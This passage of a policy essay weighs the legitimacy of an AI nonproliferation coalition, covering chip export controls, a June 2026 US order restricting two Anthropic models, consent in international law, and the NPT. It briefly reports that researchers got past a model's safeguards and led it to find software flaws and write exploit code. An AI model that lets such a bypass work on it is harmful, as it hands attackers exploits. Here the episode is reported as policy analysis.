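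Washington added new conditions on American equipment after TSMC had already built its factories around it. A defender can say that a seller may attach conditions to a machine, and that a buyer who dislikes them can buy another. That argument would be persuasive if the new conditions had been in the original bargain.

Washington has also worked through other governments. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. After American lobbying, the Dutch government declined in 2019 to renew ASML's licence to ship one to China. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of other chipmaking equipment. That October Washington claimed control over exports of two more ASML models because they contained American parts, however few. The Dutch government took over the licensing of those models in September 2024.

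The Dutch and Japanese governments formally consented, and they may well have shared some of the American worries. But a government that expects Washington to impose a rule anyway has less choice than it seems to. Washington's December 2024 rules made this fairly plain, because they exempted equipment from countries such as the Netherlands and Japan that had adopted comparable controls.

America's allies have resisted American export controls on their own companies. In June 1982 Ronald Reagan tried to stop European companies from using American technology to build a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that this violated international law, Britain ordered companies to fulfil their contracts, and Reagan withdrew the measure in November. The European governments were defending their authority over their own companies, so they did not need to claim that Moscow had a right to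 the equipment.

### Three groups of countries

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule during its last week in office, in January 2025. The rule would have rationed advanced chips for nearly the whole world.

| Group | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, France, Japan and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
| Second | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland | A basic national cap equal to about 50,000 H100s over three years, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies |
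| Third | China, Russia, Iran and others under an American arms embargo | Practically none |

The fifty thousand chips in the opening case would have used up the basic allowance of a country in the second group. Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were in that group, although they share a single market with the ten in the first group. The rule would also have required licences to export the weights, or internal numbers, of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That threshold is a hundred times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty.

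The rule did not forbid Poland to develop AI, and Poland had no legal claim to American chips. But it ranked countries by how much the US government trusted them, and those countries had no vote on the ranking. It also let American companies train models of any size, so it resembled a selective ban even though it worked by restricting sales.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. It said the rule had "stifled American innovation", as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes. It also said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier.

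### Where chip controls stand in late 2026

The US government has since bargained country by country. In November 2025 it approved sales of up to 35,000 of what were then Nvidia's newest chips to each of two companies, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia, subject to security and reporting conditions. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 percent. The Commerce Department began considering such sales case by case in January 2026, and that November it still offered China nothing better.

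Taking 25 percent of the proceeds from H200 sales does not support the safety argument for the controls. A government may sensibly decide that the chip is not dangerous enough to withhold, but if it were dangerous, taking a share of the proceeds would not make it less dangerous. Other countries may also conclude that the controls are partly about money.

The 16 November extension to data centres abroad is a different kind of restriction, because US rules now affect which customers a foreign company may serve from its own premises.

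### When refusing to sell becomes forbidding others to sell

Suppose a Malaysian company wants to open a data centre. If Washington bars Nvidia from supplying it, that is a plain refusal. If Washington allows the sale on condition that the company doesn't rent the chips to Chinese customers, the company can still decline the deal. It has less choice if Washington adds the condition after the chips have been delivered. If Washington then tells a Korean factory not to supply the company either, it is giving orders to a business in another country.

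The Commerce Department went further on the day it withdrew the Diffusion Rule, warning that anyone who used Huawei's Ascend AI chips, anywhere in the world, risked breaking American export law because the chips had probably been made with American technology. A third government was now threatening both a willing Chinese seller and a willing Malaysian buyer. The department soon softened its wording but kept the warning.

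The coalition therefore needs the consent of every other government whose companies it wants to bind, but not of the government it refuses to supply. If South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands freely join, each can refuse to supply the target on its own authority, and the target has no better legal complaint than it had against the first refusal.

A country denied chips may have a moral objection even if it has no legal one. American competition law generally lets a company refuse a customer, but often forbids competitors to agree to refuse the same customer, because that leaves the customer with nowhere else to go. MIRI's plan to deny non-parties chips, chipmaking machines and some raw materials would have the same effect. It would also fail Nozick's test. He argued that a researcher who invents a drug may refuse to sell it because others can still make it themselves, but the coalition would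 both withhold chips and stop others from making them. This does not make the plan wrong, because it is meant to prevent a danger to everyone alive, which an ordinary refusal to sell is not. But the coalition would then be justifying its embargo by that danger, as it would justify a military strike, and could no longer say that it was merely declining to trade.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

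In June 2026 the American government applied export controls to AI models themselves. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of one model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, to defend computer systems. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon researchers then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government.

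On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, barring it from giving any foreign national access to two of its models without a licence, whether abroad or in its own San Francisco offices. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which draws on a copy seen by Bloomberg. He cited rules meant to keep civilian technology from the military intelligence services of adversaries. Harvard Law Review points out that those rules concern users from a set list of countries, including Russia and China, while the order also covered Canadians and Germans.

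Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government gave the company only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted them to use a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

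According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's method had led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings, and the government has published no evidence to compare them with. If the findings are correct, anything dangerous that the order denied foreigners was available to them elsewhere.

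On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that he withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, citing his department's evaluation of the remaining risk that they would reach the wrong hands. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the method in more than 99 percent of cases. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

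The order may have been unlawful even under American law. American rules restrict the "release" of technology to foreigners, but someone who types a question into Fable 5 never sees its weights or source code. Harvard Law Review calls it a considerable stretch to treat the answer as a release, and notes that the Commerce Department had classed cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The government's best argument was that foreign laboratories can train their own models on the answers, a practice called distillation that Anthropic itself had complained about. At least one company sued on 23 June.

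### What the allies objected to

The United States made no exception for its allies. Downing Street asked for one and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web (2026). The allies were angry, but hardly any of their leaders claimed a right to the models.

Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, came closest to accepting the enforcers' reply. "Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation," he said on 14 June (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). He thought the mistake would be to accept the dependence and not build alternatives. The European Commission was a little more critical. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, accepted that the new models raised serious security concerns but said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic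 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*).

At the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June, Emmanuel Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of such models, but described the order as a "strictly nationalist" reaction, according to Newsday (2026). He wanted democracies to share access and to keep authoritarian governments out. That would have admitted France but kept the distinction between insiders and outsiders, so it is unlikely to satisfy Pakistan.

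Two members of the European Parliament criticized the United States in Renew Europe's *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models* (2026). Christophe Grudler, from France, said that the United States had a "kill-switch" over essential technologies and was willing to use it. Bart Groothuis, from the Netherlands, complained of a "nobody but us" mentality. He argued that software is vulnerable everywhere, but that the order suspending access left the remedy to Americans alone.

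Groothuis's point is the most serious of these, because it doesn't depend on a general right to buy. If American companies build systems that can break into a Dutch hospital's computers, and an American order denies the Dutch the best tool for finding the weaknesses first, the Netherlands is worse off than if nobody had built the systems. Nozick's researcher may keep his drug to himself, but he would lose that right if he had also spread the disease. Likewise, a coalition whose members created a danger has a stronger duty to share defenses against it than an ordinary seller has.

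The order restricted the use of two finished models but not the development of new ones. French and Canadian laboratories could still train rivals, and their governments now had more reason to fund them. Macron promised more money for French AI, and Groothuis called for European models, including open-weight ones that anyone can download. This is a bad result for a government that wants fewer countries building advanced AI. Cutting off chips as well might prevent it, but the excluded countries would then have neither the models nor the means to make their own.

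### The trade rules of the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the best precedent for pressing outsiders to join a ban without using force. Under Article 4, members stopped importing the chemicals from non-members. They later stopped exporting the chemicals to non-members and stopped buying refrigerators and other goods containing the chemicals from them. A country that stayed out risked losing both its supplies and its export markets. South Korea, which made refrigerators and electronics for export, is often cited as a country that joined partly for this reason. Every UN member had joined by 2009, and no government ever challenged the restrictions under trade law.

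Outsiders could tolerate the pressure because members had to give up the same chemicals. Rich countries went first, while developing countries with low consumption had ten extra years. China and India stayed out until the members agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help pay for the change. Seven developing and seven developed countries run the fund. Two-thirds of the members can vote to tighten the limits for everyone. Since 1990, that two-thirds has had to include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest, so neither group alone can impose stricter limits on the other.

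Article 4 also has a clause that an AI agreement could copy. A country that never joined could trade as though it had signed if it showed the members that it was obeying the limits. The penalty was for using the chemicals, so a government with its own reasons for not signing could still avoid it.

Two differences weaken the Montreal Protocol as a precedent for an AI coalition. Companies found substitutes for most uses of ozone-depleting chemicals, so countries outside the treaty could give them up and still have refrigerators. Advanced chips have no substitute, and hospitals need them as much as reckless laboratories do. The protocol could also give poorer countries ten more years to comply without dooming the ozone layer, whereas the enforcers of AI nonproliferation believe that humanity might not survive a single exception.

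The clause for compliant outsiders could still work, because a coalition could sell chips to any non-party that let inspectors confirm it was staying below the training limits, whether or not its government recognised the coalition's authority. The coalition would need that government's consent to the inspections, but not to the treaty.

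## Whose consent counts when development endangers outsiders

A government that refuses both the ban and the inspectors leaves the coalition with nothing to offer. The government objects that nobody may limit what happens on its territory without its consent. People in other countries can also object that they did not consent, because nobody asked them whether they would accept a risk of being killed by what a data centre develops in a country where they cannot vote.

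### Two refusals

The developer exposes outsiders to a danger they never accepted, just as the enforcer imposes a prohibition on targets who never agreed to it. Since both act without consent, neither can win the argument by pointing out that the other does.

Requiring the consent of everyone a project endangers would let any one of 8.2 billion people stop it, and would make it nearly impossible to build a reactor or a dam. But if a prohibition needs the agreement of every state it binds, any state can refuse and carry on as before. Someone has to decide which kind of consent to require, and the two sides disagree about that too.

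International law mostly requires the consent of the state that a rule would bind, rather than of the outsiders its conduct endangers. Guzman (2012), in *Against Consent*, gives the example of a state that pollutes a river. Unless a rule forbids the pollution, the state downstream can only bribe, shame or pressure its neighbour into stopping. He also notes that the consent rule doesn't protect states from agreements made by others. The members of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, have all consented to its practices, but the countries that pay more for oil have not. The absence of a rule favours whoever acts, and international law has almost no rules on AI development that endangers outsiders. Druzin and colleagues find that neither the European Union's AI Act nor the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI directly addresses the risk of extinction.

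Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, which Fung and Gray (2024) discuss in *The All-Affected Principle*, offers a close parallel. A billionaire in Texas cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere. Some countries get milder weather and others get worse storms, and one of the harmed countries sends soldiers to stop him. Neither he nor the soldiers asked for the consent of the people they affected, but the harmed countries had no vote in Texas and no other democratic way to protect themselves.

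### What could break the tie

A country that obeys a training limit may lose profits, prestige and perhaps some medicines, while outsiders may lose their lives if the project goes ahead and goes wrong. This difference in harm favours the coalition as long as the danger is real and the coalition enforces the limit with something like an embargo. If the coalition risks a war, its enforcement could also do enormous harm.

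Unlike extinction, a ban can also be reversed, but lifting it would not bring back an engineer killed in an air strike or a patient who died waiting for a drug that a better model might have found.

Outsiders also have a stronger complaint when a company endangers the world and keeps the profits, because they bear the risk and get nothing in return. They might lose even if the technology worked perfectly, since its owner could use it to dominate them. A developer could answer part of this complaint by sharing the benefits. An enforcer that keeps building AI at home is open to the same complaint, since it gains from the prohibition it imposes on others.

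Finally, the two impositions leave people with different choices later. A government that postpones a training run can start it next year if the evidence improves, but nobody can recall a dangerous system that has escaped. The enforcer can claim this advantage only if the targets have some way to get the ban reconsidered. Although the targets would still be alive to object, they too would lose their choice if the coalition alone decided when the ban ends.

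If the danger is substantial, these considerations favour a temporary general ban, backed by an embargo, over letting the project continue. They give much less support to an air strike, and little to a ban that enriches the enforcer. But they don't settle what to do when the two sides disagree about how large the danger is, and consent then matters again because somebody has to judge its size.

### Why a government's refusal should count

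Besson (2016), in *State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making*, starts from reasonable disagreement, which occurs among people who argue in good faith and reason as well as they can. Within a democracy, a majority vote settles such disagreements while treating citizens as equals. The world has no common electorate, and states remain the main institutions through which people can hold large-scale power to account. Besson therefore wants international law to require the consent of democratic states, which gives their citizens an equal voice and helps small states resist domination by large ones.

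On Besson's view, the law's authority comes mostly from its ability to coordinate people who need a common rule but disagree about what it should be. Consent does not create that authority. But if a democratic state refuses to consent to a rule, it has no moral duty to obey it, even though the rule may still be valid law. If a democracy put the risk of extinction at 0.1 percent and wanted the medicines, its refusal would count even if its estimate was wrong.

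Besson limits the exception to states that meet minimal democratic standards, and those states cannot use it to escape absolute duties, such as the prohibition of torture. Their consent must also be free, fair and informed, which casts doubt on a signature that a coalition obtained by threatening to cut off a country's chip supply.

Part of her argument weakens if the enforcers are right about the danger. She thinks a global democracy is not yet possible partly because people around the world do not have equal and interdependent stakes in common decisions. A technology that could kill everyone would give them almost exactly such stakes. That would weaken the case for letting each state decide for itself, but it would strengthen the case for a common decision, which a coalition deciding for everyone else does not provide.

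Lister (2011), in *The Legitimating Role of Consent in International Law*, draws on John Locke's idea of a social contract to argue that actual consent is both possible and appropriate as a source of legitimacy for much of international law. He makes an exception for narrowly understood peremptory norms, which bind states even without their consent. *Significance of State Consent for the Legitimate Authority of Customary International Law* gives slavery, torture, genocide and aggression as examples of what these norms outlaw.

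The coalition would like to add superintelligence to that list. A rule against knowingly exposing humanity to extinction might belong there, but the case for including a ban on training runs above 10^24 operations is weaker, because Scher and colleagues set that limit cautiously, without knowing at what scale training becomes dangerous. Aggression is also on the list, so the coalition could not invoke these norms without accepting the one that most restricts its own use of force.

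### The cost of giving every state a veto

Buchanan, in *The Legitimacy of the International Legal System*, thinks the system's legitimacy depends on justice and that the consent of states cannot confer it. Guzman's objection is more practical. Suppose cleaning up one country's factories would cost it less than its neighbour would gain from cleaner air. The two countries together would be better off, but the polluter would pay the whole cost, so it may refuse.

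Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. A Kaldor-Hicks improvement only requires that the winners gain more than the losers lose. Requiring every state's consent blocks any Kaldor-Hicks improvement that leaves even one state worse off, unless the winners compensate the losers. A country that trains a dangerous model resembles a polluter, except that it would also be among the victims.

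The coalition could therefore try paying the holdout. The fifty thousand chips in the opening case would cost about $1.6 billion, or 20 cents for each person alive. Even if the government wanted a hundred times as much, the price would be $20 a head, far less than a war would cost. But other governments might then start dangerous projects to get paid to stop. Guzman warns that the consent rule invites this kind of strategic holdout and that agreement becomes harder as the number of parties grows.

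An apparent incentive can also be a threat. In the 1990s, developing countries accepted stronger patent and copyright rules as part of the agreement that created the World Trade Organization. Guzman suggests that rich countries may have gained their consent by offering better access to markets, or may have made them choose between accepting the rules and being shut out of the trading system. MIRI's plan for non-parties can be interpreted in the same two ways.

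Consent is also poor evidence of what people want when their government does not represent them. Guzman calls this a serious problem but thinks international law has to accept governments as they are, short of investigating how each one works.

An enforcer can use Guzman's account of the problem, but his solution is much milder than coercion. He wants countries to give more weight to the recommendations of international organisations and the rulings of tribunals, even when these are not binding, and he would keep the state as the main political unit. His most ambitious example of deciding without unanimity is the European Union, but its members agreed beforehand that the others could outvote them, and the government in the opening case made no such agreement.

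### A say for everyone affected

The political scientist Robert Dahl proposed that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government, a rule known as the all-affected principle. Dahl thought it was probably the best general rule of inclusion anyone would find, but he saw how far it could extend. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should be allowed to vote in American elections.

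The political philosopher Robert Goodin accepts most of that conclusion. In his chapter of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (Fung and Gray, 2024), he argues that it once made sense to vote only with the people nearby because their actions affected you most often and most deeply, but that distance no longer offers the same protection. He would give foreigners a vote at least on the kinds of laws that systematically affect them.

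Some people prefer the all-subjected principle, under which only people bound by a law should have a say in making it. Goodin replies that this would also enfranchise many foreigners, since states already claim the right to punish people abroad for counterfeiting their currency or planning terrorism against them. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that it is best to treat the all-subjected principle as part of the all-affected one.

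In the opening case, a ban that claims to bind a non-party subjects that country's people to a rule, so both principles would give them a say in it. The data centre endangers outsiders who are not subject to the laws that govern it, so only the all-affected principle gives them a say in whether the project goes ahead. If the coalition relies on that principle to demand a say over a foreign laboratory, it must also give affected foreigners, including the developer's citizens, a say over its own laboratories and air strikes.

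Deciding how much say each person should get is harder. *Future People, the All Affected Principle* distinguishes giving everyone an equal chance to take part from giving each person influence in proportion to her stake. If everyone in the world had an equal vote, a target country of 50 million people would have 0.6 percent of the votes.

If votes were assigned in proportion to people's stakes, each country's share would depend on the disputed risk. In a hypothetical example, a training run gives everyone alive a 10 percent chance of dying. A strike would remove that danger but give each of the target country's 50 million people a 5 percent chance of dying in a war. If a person's stake is the amount by which the strike would change her chance of dying, it is 5 percentage points in the target country and 10 everywhere else. The target's people would then get 0.3 percent of the votes. If the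 run carried only a 0.1 percent risk, they would get 23 percent, and at 0.01 percent they would get 75 percent. Assigning the votes would therefore require first deciding how dangerous the run is, which the vote was supposed to help decide.

Under the proportional version, the principle can also take influence away from people, as *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* points out. The paper adds that rights based on interests need not be equal.

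Stilz, in *Self Determination and the All Affected Principle*, criticises proposals to redraw political boundaries on the basis of the all-affected principle. She interprets the principle as a right to take part in the procedure that governs a decision, which is stronger than being allowed to plead one's case or having one's interests considered. A worldwide vote on a training run is not going to happen, so in practice only the weaker options are available. A hearing for the target of enforcement, or an advocate for the countries in danger, would be a real improvement, but it would not be democratic consent.

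A vote would not always answer the complaint. Fung and Gray note that some apparent violations of the principle may be better understood as denials of fundamental rights. If a missile kills an engineer at the data centre, her family will object more to her being killed than to her being outvoted. People killed by a reckless training run would have the same objection to its developer.

### What an election authorises

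About 77 million people, slightly less than 1 percent of the world's population, voted for Donald Trump in 2024. They and the other Americans who accept the result gave him authority to govern the United States, but they could not give him authority over Indians or Brazilians because they had no such authority themselves.

Courts, newspapers and opposition parties expose some abuses abroad, so an American official might argue that elections make a government more trustworthy even towards people who cannot vote in them. But elections protect foreigners only as far as voters care about them, and Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would want to punish their leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit.

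A democracy enforcing a rule against an autocracy has one advantage. On Besson's account, the autocrat cannot claim that his refusal exempts him from a rule that otherwise has authority, because his subjects have no equal voice in that refusal. But he needs an exemption only if the rule has authority. If a coalition simply announces a rule for everyone else, he can deny that it ever had authority, and his own lack of a mandate does not give the coalition one.

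Being elected gives the U.S. government no advantage over India's or Brazil's, which are also elected. India's ruling party won about 236 million votes in 2024, three times as many as Trump. If votes at home gave a government authority abroad, India would have a better claim to command the United States than the United States would have to command India. Washington could still argue that it understands the danger better, but that is a claim about knowledge, and an autocracy with good scientists could make it too.

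MIRI's two-member council does badly on this test because it would give a vote to a one-party state, whose refusal Besson would not count, but no vote to the world's largest democracy.

### Counting people and counting states

The UN's 2024 projections put the world's population in mid-2025 at 8.23 billion, including 347 million people in the United States, 1.416 billion in China and 1.464 billion in India.

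| States deciding | Share of the world's people | Share of UN members |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.2% | 0.5% |
| United States and China | 21.4% | 1.0% |
| United States, China and India | 39.2% | 1.6% |
| The seven most populous states | about 51% | 3.6% |
| The 97 least populous states | less than 4% | 50.3% |

Adding India to a council of the United States and China would nearly double the council's share of the world's population but barely change its share of governments. Also adding Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil would bring it to just over half of humanity, with 186 governments still outside.

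If each government has one vote, the 97 least populous states could win a majority vote in the General Assembly, although together they have fewer people than the United States. If only people who live under elected governments count, the United States and China would together represent 4.2 percent of humanity, because China's people would not count, while the United States and India would represent 22 percent.

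All these figures favor the council, since they count a whole population as agreeing whenever its government does. Even so, the United States does not come close to a majority on any of them.

A rule could require a majority of both states and people. For most of its decisions, the European Union requires 55 percent of member governments, representing at least 65 percent of its population. Among UN members, that would be 107 states with about 5.35 billion people. Neither the seven giants nor the 97 smallest states could pass a ban by themselves. The United States and China could not block one together, because the other 191 states have nearly 79 percent of the world's people. If India joined them, the rest would fall short of 65 percent. The two leading powers would probably dislike this rule because they could not block a ban without other states, which is also why it would be fairer to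 everyone else.

### What opinion polls show

Governments cannot poll the whole world before acting, but pollsters have asked people in some countries whether they want superintelligence at all.

| Country and date | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| United States, September 2023 | About 1,100 people | 63% said regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence |
| Britain, 16–17 January 2025 | 2,344 adults | 60% favoured outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans |
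| United States, 29 September–5 October 2025 | 2,000 adults | 64% said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed |

YouGov carried out the first poll for the AI Policy Institute and the second for ControlAI. The Future of Life Institute commissioned the third. All three organisations chose the questions, and they had an interest in the answers because they campaign for tighter control of AI. The results are close, but the questions differ. The third poll's question groups people who would accept superhuman AI once it was proven safe with people who would never accept it.

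The majorities are too large to be sampling error. Only 5 percent in the last poll supported fast, unregulated development, which weakens any claim that American voters have asked their government to race. People vote for a president for many reasons, so a poll can be better evidence than an election of what they think about AI development.

The British and American results are much weaker evidence of what people worldwide think, because the two countries together have about 5 percent of the world's population. Scher and colleagues cite a public statement against superintelligence with tens of thousands of signatures, but signatories choose themselves, so their number shows how many people feel strongly but doesn't measure the opinion of a whole population.

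The three results also concern development, not enforcement. Someone who wants her own government to outlaw superintelligence has not agreed to sanctions on a foreign country, let alone to bombing it. Pollsters would learn more by naming the measure, describing its likely harms, and surveying people in the target country as well as in the coalition. They could also ask whether respondents would accept the same treatment if their own country were building superintelligence.

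Even a perfectly accurate poll would not amount to consent. If 60 percent of people in a target country told a pollster they supported a strike, the other 40 percent would not have agreed to it, and the supporters would have had no say in its terms and no way to withdraw once it was under way.

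## Whether an enforcer that breaks its own rule may still enforce it

Suppose the government in the opening case discovers that the coalition's leading member is training a model ten times larger than the government's own. The government can then accuse the coalition of hypocrisy without having to argue about whose consent counts, and people will understand the complaint even if they don't know the UN Charter.

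### Four charges of hypocrisy

The complaint can mean at least four things:

1. Double standard: the enforcer does what it forbids.
2. Broken bargain: the enforcer has not kept the promise that won other states' consent.
3. Favouritism: the enforcer punishes its enemies and spares its friends.
4. False motive: the enforcer is not acting for the reason it gives.

An enforcer's double standard is mainly evidence about what it believes. A country that warns that superintelligence could kill everyone, but keeps building it, either doubts its own warning or considers itself an exception. The warning can still be correct, just as a doctor who smokes can be right about cigarettes, and the enforcer's own project does not make the target's any safer.

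A country that gave up a technology in return for a promise can argue that it is no longer bound if the other side breaks that promise. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties partly supports this, since a serious breach by one party sometimes lets others suspend a treaty. A non-party can't use this argument, because nobody promised it anything.

An enforcer's favouritism does not make those it punishes innocent. A driver caught speeding was speeding, even if the police always let their friends go. But letting friends go shows that the police care about something other than speed. If the danger is an AI system that escapes its makers' control, a friend's laboratory needs to be stopped as urgently as an enemy's. An enforcer that spares the friend therefore also fails to remove the danger.

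Whether a particular act was right depends little on whether the enforcer's stated motive was sincere. If a country destroyed a dangerous laboratory only to ruin a competitor, the laboratory would still be gone. But the insincerity would hurt the country's credibility later, when it asked other governments to trust intelligence they could not see.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

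The NPT, in force since 1970, is the longest-running test of these charges, because it bars most of its 191 members from having the nuclear weapons that five of them keep. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China count as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other country has to join as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

Article I forbids the five to give nuclear weapons to anyone or to help other countries make them. The others promise in Article II not to receive, make or otherwise acquire them. They get two things in return. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy, as long as they keep to the ban, and commits members that can share equipment and knowledge to do so. Article VI commits every member to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date and on nuclear disarmament.

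One half of the bargain, the Article II promise not to build a bomb, is easier to check than the other, the Article VI promise to negotiate disarmament. Inspectors visit countries to see whether they have built a bomb, but Article VI sets no deadline or number of warheads and provides for no inspections. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that states must bring the disarmament negotiations to a conclusion as well as pursue them, but its opinion was not binding.

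The countries without nuclear weapons also gave up their best means of pressure in 1995, when they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely. Its original term was 25 years, and they could have refused to renew it or renewed it only for a short time. Reif (2013) finds it hard to imagine them agreeing if the five had denied any duty to disarm. In 2000 the five went further and gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, one of thirteen practical steps the members adopted that year.

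### How the five have kept their side

Nine countries had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). Russia and the United States owned almost 86 percent of them. About 9,745 of the total were in military stockpiles for potential use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. The total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. China's arsenal grew from about 600 to 620 during 2025. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

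The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty can point out that more than four-fifths of the world's warheads have gone since the mid-1980s, when there were about 70,000. American officials have cited such cuts as proof that they are complying with Article VI. But all nine nuclear-armed countries are modernising their arsenals. The United States is developing a new land-based missile, and the project is late. Kristensen and Korda therefore expect the current missile to stay in service until at least 2050, eighty years after Article VI came into force.

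A lawyer could still defend the five nuclear-weapon states, since Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires them to negotiate but sets no deadline for finishing. It is harder to defend them against the charge that they got other states' lasting commitment not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for a promise they have put off indefinitely.

Many of the other members lost patience. In July 2017, 122 countries voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bars its members from having nuclear weapons. It came into force in January 2021 and has more than seventy members, none of them nuclear-armed. On the day of the vote, the United States, Britain and France said that they would never join, that their legal obligations would therefore not change, and that they would not accept any claim that the treaty contributed to customary law. The government in the opening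 case makes the same argument about the coalition's ban on AI training. Three of the governments most likely to enforce such a ban have already defended a non-party's right to ignore a treaty that most countries voted for.

### India's complaint and India's exemption

India never joined the NPT, so it could not accuse the treaty's five recognised nuclear powers of breaking a promise to it. After India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to its prime minister, defended the tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998). Singh argued that most rich countries either had nuclear weapons or sheltered under an ally's, and that the treaty's 1995 extension had made this arrangement permanent. If deterrence worked in the West, he asked, "by what reasoning will it not work in India?" He also complained that China had violated the treaty by helping Pakistan's nuclear programme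 and had not been penalised.

Singh's question is hard for the five to answer, because they justify their own arsenals by claiming that nuclear weapons keep the peace. But that doesn't show that an Indian bomb made anyone safer, and Pakistan tested its own weapons about two weeks after India did. Singh demanded either disarmament by everyone or equal security for everyone. Both would treat countries equally, but only disarmament reduces the number of bombs. The choice matters more for AI, because if nobody can control superintelligence, giving every country an equal right to build it would multiply the danger. The only sensible form of equality would then be for nobody to build it.

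Some Indians also accused their own government of false motives. A critic in Himal Southasian pointed out that India's relations with China had improved and that it was militarily safer than ten years before. He added that India's official doctrine had called nuclear deterrence "abhorrent", and he did not believe the tests had anything to do with fighting nuclear apartheid. He may have been right about the motive, but the inequality Singh described was real.

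Ten years later India got an exemption. After India's first nuclear test, in 1974, countries that export nuclear technology had formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Since 1992 its members had generally refused to sell reactors or fuel to any non-nuclear-weapon state that did not open all its nuclear sites to inspection, and India still counted as a non-nuclear-weapon state under this rule. In September 2008, at Washington's urging, the group waived the condition for India. India kept its weapons. In return for the waiver, it promised to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones, let inspectors into the civilian ones, and keep refraining from nuclear tests. Pakistan wanted a similar deal and did not get one.

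There were respectable reasons for treating India and Pakistan differently. Abdul Qadeer Khan, the head of Pakistan's enrichment programme, had run a network that sold bomb technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, while India had a much better record on exports. The nuclear deal with India also put more of its reactors under inspection. But countries such as Brazil and South Africa had given up nuclear weapons programmes to get full nuclear trade, and India got that trade while keeping its weapons. Washington also wanted India as a counterweight to China, a motive unrelated to nonproliferation. India had condemned the nonproliferation system for dividing states into two classes, and the deal gave it a special place in that system.

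### Iran and the 2026 Review Conference

Israel has nuclear weapons, though it has never admitted it, and it never joined the NPT. In June 2025 it reversed the usual roles by bombing the nuclear sites of Iran, which is a party to the treaty, and the United States then joined the attack. Whether or not the strikes were legal, nobody has bombed Israel's reactor at Dimona to enforce nonproliferation, and the United States has protected Israel from pressure over its arsenal for decades.

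The charge of favouritism is therefore well founded, but it does not excuse Iran, which was in breach of its inspection obligations at the time. Other governments may still draw an unfortunate lesson from the case, because Israel went unpunished for keeping an uninspected arsenal outside the treaty and treaty membership did not protect Iran.

The NPT's members met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 for their five-yearly review and failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Arms Control Today, 2026) cites diplomats who said the United States had insisted on a passage faulting Iran. Iran rejected the passage and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected sites. Nuclear powers had blocked agreement at the two previous conferences, Russia in 2022 over references to a Ukrainian nuclear plant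 it had occupied, and the United States in 2015 over a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction.

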